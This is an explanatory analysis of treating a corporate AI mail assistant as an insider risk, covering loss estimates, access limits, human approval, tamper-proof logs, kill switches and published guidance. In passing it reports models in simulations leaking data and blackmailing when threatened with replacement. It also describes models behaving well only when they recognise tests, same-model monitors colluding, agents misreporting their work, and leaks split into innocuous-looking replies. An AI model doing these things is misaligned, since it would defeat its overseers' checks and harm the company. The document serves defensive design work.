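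Those odds depend on guesses about how often the assistant meets a serious conflict and how often it then does harm. With one conflict a year, misaligned action would rank above exfiltration if more than 3.2% of conflicts ended in a harmful act. In the 2026 simulations, models sent confidential information outside the company in about 3.5% of runs. The ranking could therefore depend on whether a rate from deliberately provoked models applies to an ordinary office, which nobody knows.

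The ranking also depends on the loss per event. If a misaligned action cost $2 million, it would have to happen 0.08 times a year to match exfiltration's expected loss. That is above the range, so misaligned action couldn't come first. At $10 million, the break-even would be 0.016 times a year.

The team is unlikely to settle the ranking soon, but it may not have to. It can list the controls it would want under different assumptions about the model, and start with the ones that appear under all of them.

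### Controls that help under every assumption

The team could assume that the model is honest but easy to fool, that it makes mistakes, or that it may pursue aims of its own. Here "the insider assumption" means the third of these, which is narrower than the official definitions of insider risk. Four controls help in all three cases.

| Control | Honest but easy to fool | Makes mistakes | May have its own aims |
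|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to what the employee asking may open | An injected email reaches one mailbox instead of 2,000 | A mistake can damage fewer records | The assistant has less to leak and sees less that might provoke it |
| No unapproved route out of the company | Stolen data stays inside | A misaddressed contract stays inside | Leaked data stays inside |
| Human approval for acts the company can't undo | A person sees the stranger's address | A person can spot the wrong attachment | A person can refuse, if the screen shows the real message |
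| Logs the assistant can't edit | The team can find the email that misled it | The team can trace and reverse bad edits | The team has evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant |

Narrowing access is the obvious first step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote, gives an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. That is much like the mail assistant's service account. Under the insider assumption, narrow access reduces the likelihood of an incident as well as the loss from it, because the assistant can't react to evidence of fraud it never opens.

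Approval would be manageable for 2,000 people if each employee approved the messages the assistant sends on their behalf. Each employee makes ten requests a day, so if one in ten led to a message to an outsider, they would have one message a day to approve and could read it properly. This wouldn't stop an employee who was using the assistant to steal the customer list, so bulk data should need a second person's approval.

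The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments rather than the assistant's summary of them. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes an entry on confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. A model can write such an explanation without having aims of its own, since it can be mistaken about what it is sending.

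In the first design, the assistant writes its own activity log. The mail server and the customer database could keep better records, because they would log each message and edit regardless of what the assistant reported. The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it was asked to and its permissions allow it.

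### What the team can no longer count on

The insider assumption makes the biggest difference to how much credit the team gives its other safeguards.

The model's refusals are one example. In the exfiltration estimate, they are a control with a measurable failure rate, since the model follows the instructions in an assumed 2% of hostile emails. The team can keep using that figure for strangers' instructions, but it can't assume that the model's training will prevent misaligned action, because the insider assumption is that the training may have gone wrong. The team also has little reason to rely on a rule in the assistant's instructions, since an explicit ban often failed to prevent leaks in the 2025 simulations.

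The team also can no longer count the assistant's account of its own work as evidence. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that a company should be able to reproduce how an outcome came about "without relying on the model to attest to it". He also insists that suppliers let customers see a model's written reasoning, though he doesn't consider it dependable, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. The team can use the reasoning to find leads. If the assistant writes that it intends to withhold a message, someone should look into it, but the team shouldn't close an investigation just because the reasoning shows nothing suspicious.

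Review by another model is harder to judge. The six agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and redundant agents that check one another's output. This may work well against random mistakes, but if both agents run on the same model, whatever leads one to leak a document may lead the other to approve it. Nadella warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another, and he wants no model to verify its own work. A reviewer from a different supplier is probably better, although different suppliers' models also share some weaknesses. A fixed cap on the number of customer records per request avoids these weaknesses because no model enforces it.

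Clean test results are also weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose the assistant passes 1,000 tests, which would normally put an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If the model recognized 80% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 200 would be evidence about normal work, and the upper bound would rise to 1.5%. If it recognized all of them, the results would set no bound. The team seldom knows what share the model recognized. It can make tests look more like ordinary mail, but it should still keep monitoring after deployment, however good the results are.

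Many copies of a model can also fail together. A bad update could change the assistant's behavior in every mailbox on the same day. The team could first give each new version to 100 employees, who would make about 20,000 requests in a month. That is enough to reveal a fault that appears once in 1,000 requests, but almost certainly not one that appears once in 100 million. So the team also needs a plan for a failure across the whole company, including who would review the sent mail and how staff would work without the assistant.

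Finally, someone must be able to stop the assistant in the middle of a task, which Nadella compares to an emergency brake. This has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, so the team should disable its account at the mail server instead of telling the assistant to stop. The team should also revoke the assistant's credentials, because a task already in progress may otherwise continue.

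The mail assistant's single service account makes this harder. Revoking it would cut off all 2,000 staff, so whoever had to decide at 3 a.m. might reasonably hesitate. If each employee's session had separate credentials, the team could stop one session and leave the rest running. Credentials that expire at the end of each task, which the six agencies also recommend, would limit how long a forgotten session could do harm.

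A fast shutdown is of little use if nobody notices the problem. At the limit of 50 outside messages an hour from the earlier example, the system could send 400 messages if the alarm took eight hours, and about eight more if the shutdown took another ten minutes. The team should rehearse both detection and shutdown, and measure the time from the start of the problem to the alarm and from the alarm to the shutdown.

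### Choosing controls when the estimate spans the ranking

If the controls in the table halved the expected loss from all four threats, they would save $160,000 a year on the three familiar threats and $2,500 to $125,000 a year on misaligned action, for a total of $162,500 to $285,000. The team's uncertainty about misalignment changes the value of these controls by less than a factor of two, so it should start with them, and with the service account in particular, whether or not it believes the insider assumption.

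Suppose another control halved only the loss from misaligned action, saving $2,500 to $125,000 a year. The company should buy it at $1,000 a year and decline it at $200,000. At $40,000, the control would pay for itself only if misaligned action happened more than 0.016 times a year, so the decision depends on that frequency, which is the number the team knows least about.

For such a control, the team could try to narrow the range by counting serious conflicts. This is more practical than direct testing, which would need hundreds of millions of runs to measure events this rare. The compliance department could review five years of complaints and related mail for cases in which the assistant, doing ordinary work, would have come across ignored evidence of serious wrongdoing. If it found none, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.6 conflicts a year. The top of the team's range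 would fall from 0.05 events a year to 0.03, just under the break-even with exfiltration. The review could miss misconduct that nobody reported, so the team should treat the result as a modest improvement and not as proof.

The company can also base its decision on the risk of a loss it couldn't survive. In the earlier example, its cash and insurance would cover $3 million of losses in a year, and exfiltration had about a 1% annual chance of exceeding that. A misaligned action costing $5 million would always exceed it, so misaligned action would be the greater danger to the company's survival if it happened more than about 0.01 times a year. That is less than a third of the break-even frequency for expected loss. The company could justify spending $40,000 even if it expected fewer than 0.016 events a year. It should record protection against ruin as the reason for the spending, without changing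 its frequency estimate.

The ranking will also change as the team fixes other problems. If a better filter cut exfiltration from 0.2 leaks a year to 0.04, its expected annual cost would fall to $32,000, and misaligned action would rank above it if it happened more than 0.0064 times a year. That threshold is slightly below the middle of the team's range on a logarithmic scale, so misaligned action may deserve a higher place in next year's plan even if nobody learns anything new about it.

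### What carries over from human insider programs

Companies already limit what employees can reach, record what they do and cancel their access when they leave, and they can do the same with a model. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of a bank, where even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account. The bank treats authority as separate from ability and keeps a register of who may authorize what. The mail assistant could have its own entry, which might let it draft any reply but not change a customer's bank details.

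Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to adapt the measures it uses for staff with security clearances. For a model, these would include adversarial tests in the setting where it will work, continuous monitoring that can block an action, and further controls in case the model evades both. They also want agencies to define in advance what behavior would disqualify a model from access. This is good advice for a company, because once 2,000 people depend on an assistant, there will be pressure to excuse whatever it did. The mail assistant's team might decide to suspend the assistant immediately and hold a formal review whenever it tries to alter a log or widen its own permissions.

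The signs of motive that investigators look for in an employee, such as debts, a grievance or contact with a competitor, don't apply well to a model. The simulations suggest looking instead for pressures in the model's situation, such as replacement or a conflict over its goals. The company can influence some of these pressures by keeping sweeping missions out of the assistant's instructions and giving it a simple way to decline a task or refer a concern to the compliance department. Programs for human insiders do something similar when they approach a troubled employee before any harm occurs. But the referral has to reach someone who will respond, because in one of the 2026 scenarios the agent had already reported its concern and management had ignored it.

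The results of vetting a model apply only until its next update. A supplier may replace the model twice within six months, whereas an employee who passed a background check is still the same person.

Deterrence may not carry over from employees to AI models at all. Employees know they could lose their job or go to prison for theft, but there is little reason to expect a model to respond to such threats in the same way. The threat of replacement was one of the conditions that led models to blackmail in the 2025 simulations, so the team shouldn't use threats to control the assistant. Revoking its access works even if the assistant learns nothing, because it can no longer act.

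Insider programs for people also rely on coworkers who notice that something is wrong. The mail assistant has no such coworkers, and the six agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and that governance designed for people doesn't always suit agents. A company can make up for some of this by recording an agent's actions far more thoroughly than would be acceptable with an employee.

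### Who treats models as insiders

Nadella published his essay on October 10, 2026, and Neely reports that he repeated the message at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November. He wants companies to treat frontier models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, not because the models are "necessarily malicious". He explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment, and his case for containment doesn't depend on models having aims of their own.

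Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells identity and security products that provide some of the layers Nadella recommends. But he also writes that a supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility, and that applies to Microsoft's own models too.

In a gentler comparison, Microsoft tells security chiefs to imagine AI as "a very new, very junior person" who is smart and eager but easily misinterprets vague instructions. This comparison covers mistakes well and leads to some of the same controls as Nadella's essay, such as never relying on AI to decide who gets access. But the only reason it gives a team to doubt the assistant's account of its work is that the assistant may be confused.

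Microsoft has also drafted rules for the models themselves. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, released in September, that is meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027. The code covers Microsoft's in-house AI, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). It might make misaligned action less likely in future models, but a company that takes the insider assumption seriously would still want evidence that a model follows its code, and controls in case it doesn't.

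OWASP's agentic list includes the threat as its tenth entry, "rogue agents", which Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Others define the entry more broadly. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* includes agents that drift from their purpose and agents that someone has compromised. *Rogue agents*, from Snyk, a company that sells security tools, covers malicious and compromised agents. A team that used these broader definitions would count some injected emails together with misaligned actions. OWASP's example is the Replit agent that deleted a live database, an incident that the mail assistant's team would probably count as a mistake.

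Snyk makes the more useful point that a control checking actions one at a time may miss a harmful pattern, because each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable. If the mail assistant sent one customer's record in each of 400 ordinary-looking replies, only a running total of records sent would reveal the leak. An attacker could produce the same pattern, so a running total is worth keeping whether or not the team treats the agent as an insider.

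The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is the most cautious. It covers agents that pursue goals in unintended ways, behave differently under evaluation or misrepresent what they have done, but it uses "insider threat" for an agent that an attacker has compromised. The agencies tell organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this literally wouldn't deploy the mail assistant in its first design, because the assistant handles private mail and customer records. Like Nadella, the agencies don't estimate how often a model would act against its deployer.

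Pistillo and colleagues go furthest, which reflects how much the agencies they advise could lose. A leak of classified files could cost far more than $5 million, and precautions against a larger loss are worthwhile even if it would happen less often.

### Objections to the insider frame

One objection is that talk of insiders distracts from permissions. Constantin (2026) argues in *The hardest AI security problems* that those problems lie in what companies permit agents to do, and OWASP's vote and incident data both support a high rank for excessive agency. A company could spend months debating whether its assistant has hidden aims while the service account still has access to 2,000 mailboxes. Defenders can answer that limiting access is among the oldest parts of any insider program, and Nadella lists it among the practices to copy. That answer holds only if the team narrows the service account's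 access before it commissions elaborate misalignment tests.

Critics also worry that the frame will lead staff to see intent where there is only error. If the assistant sends a contract to the wrong person, an investigator who suspects disloyalty may overlook the fact that two customers have similar names. Such errors would also distort the team's estimates. The team expects about 15 costly mistakes in a decade, and if investigators wrongly classified one of them as misalignment, the apparent rate of misalignment would be 0.1 a year, twice the top of the team's range. Microsoft's comparison to a junior employee helps counter this tendency, because people expect someone new to make mistakes.

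Insider risk doesn't require intent, so the team can leave the cause open until someone has tried to reproduce the event. Assuming that every event is a mistake can also mislead the team, which may correct the same "mistake" repeatedly without asking why the assistant keeps making it.

A third complaint is that most of the advice is ordinary security under a dramatic name. Proponents of the advice largely agree. Nadella writes "This isn't new!" about the methods for handling powerful insiders, and traces the idea of keeping controls outside a program to the 1970s. The six agencies want organizations to manage AI within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. This helps companies with limited budgets, because most of what they would spend guarding against misaligned models also protects them from strangers' emails and the assistant's own errors.

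The main remaining difference is that the team counts controls more strictly. Suppose its register assumed that the assistant's instructions prevent 90% of misaligned actions and that a second copy of the model catches 90% of the rest. A threat otherwise listed at $250,000 a year would appear as $2,500. Under the insider assumption, the team shouldn't claim either reduction without independent evidence, so the register should still show $250,000. The difference could matter after a quiet first year, when someone proposes to save time by again letting the assistant send mail without approval.
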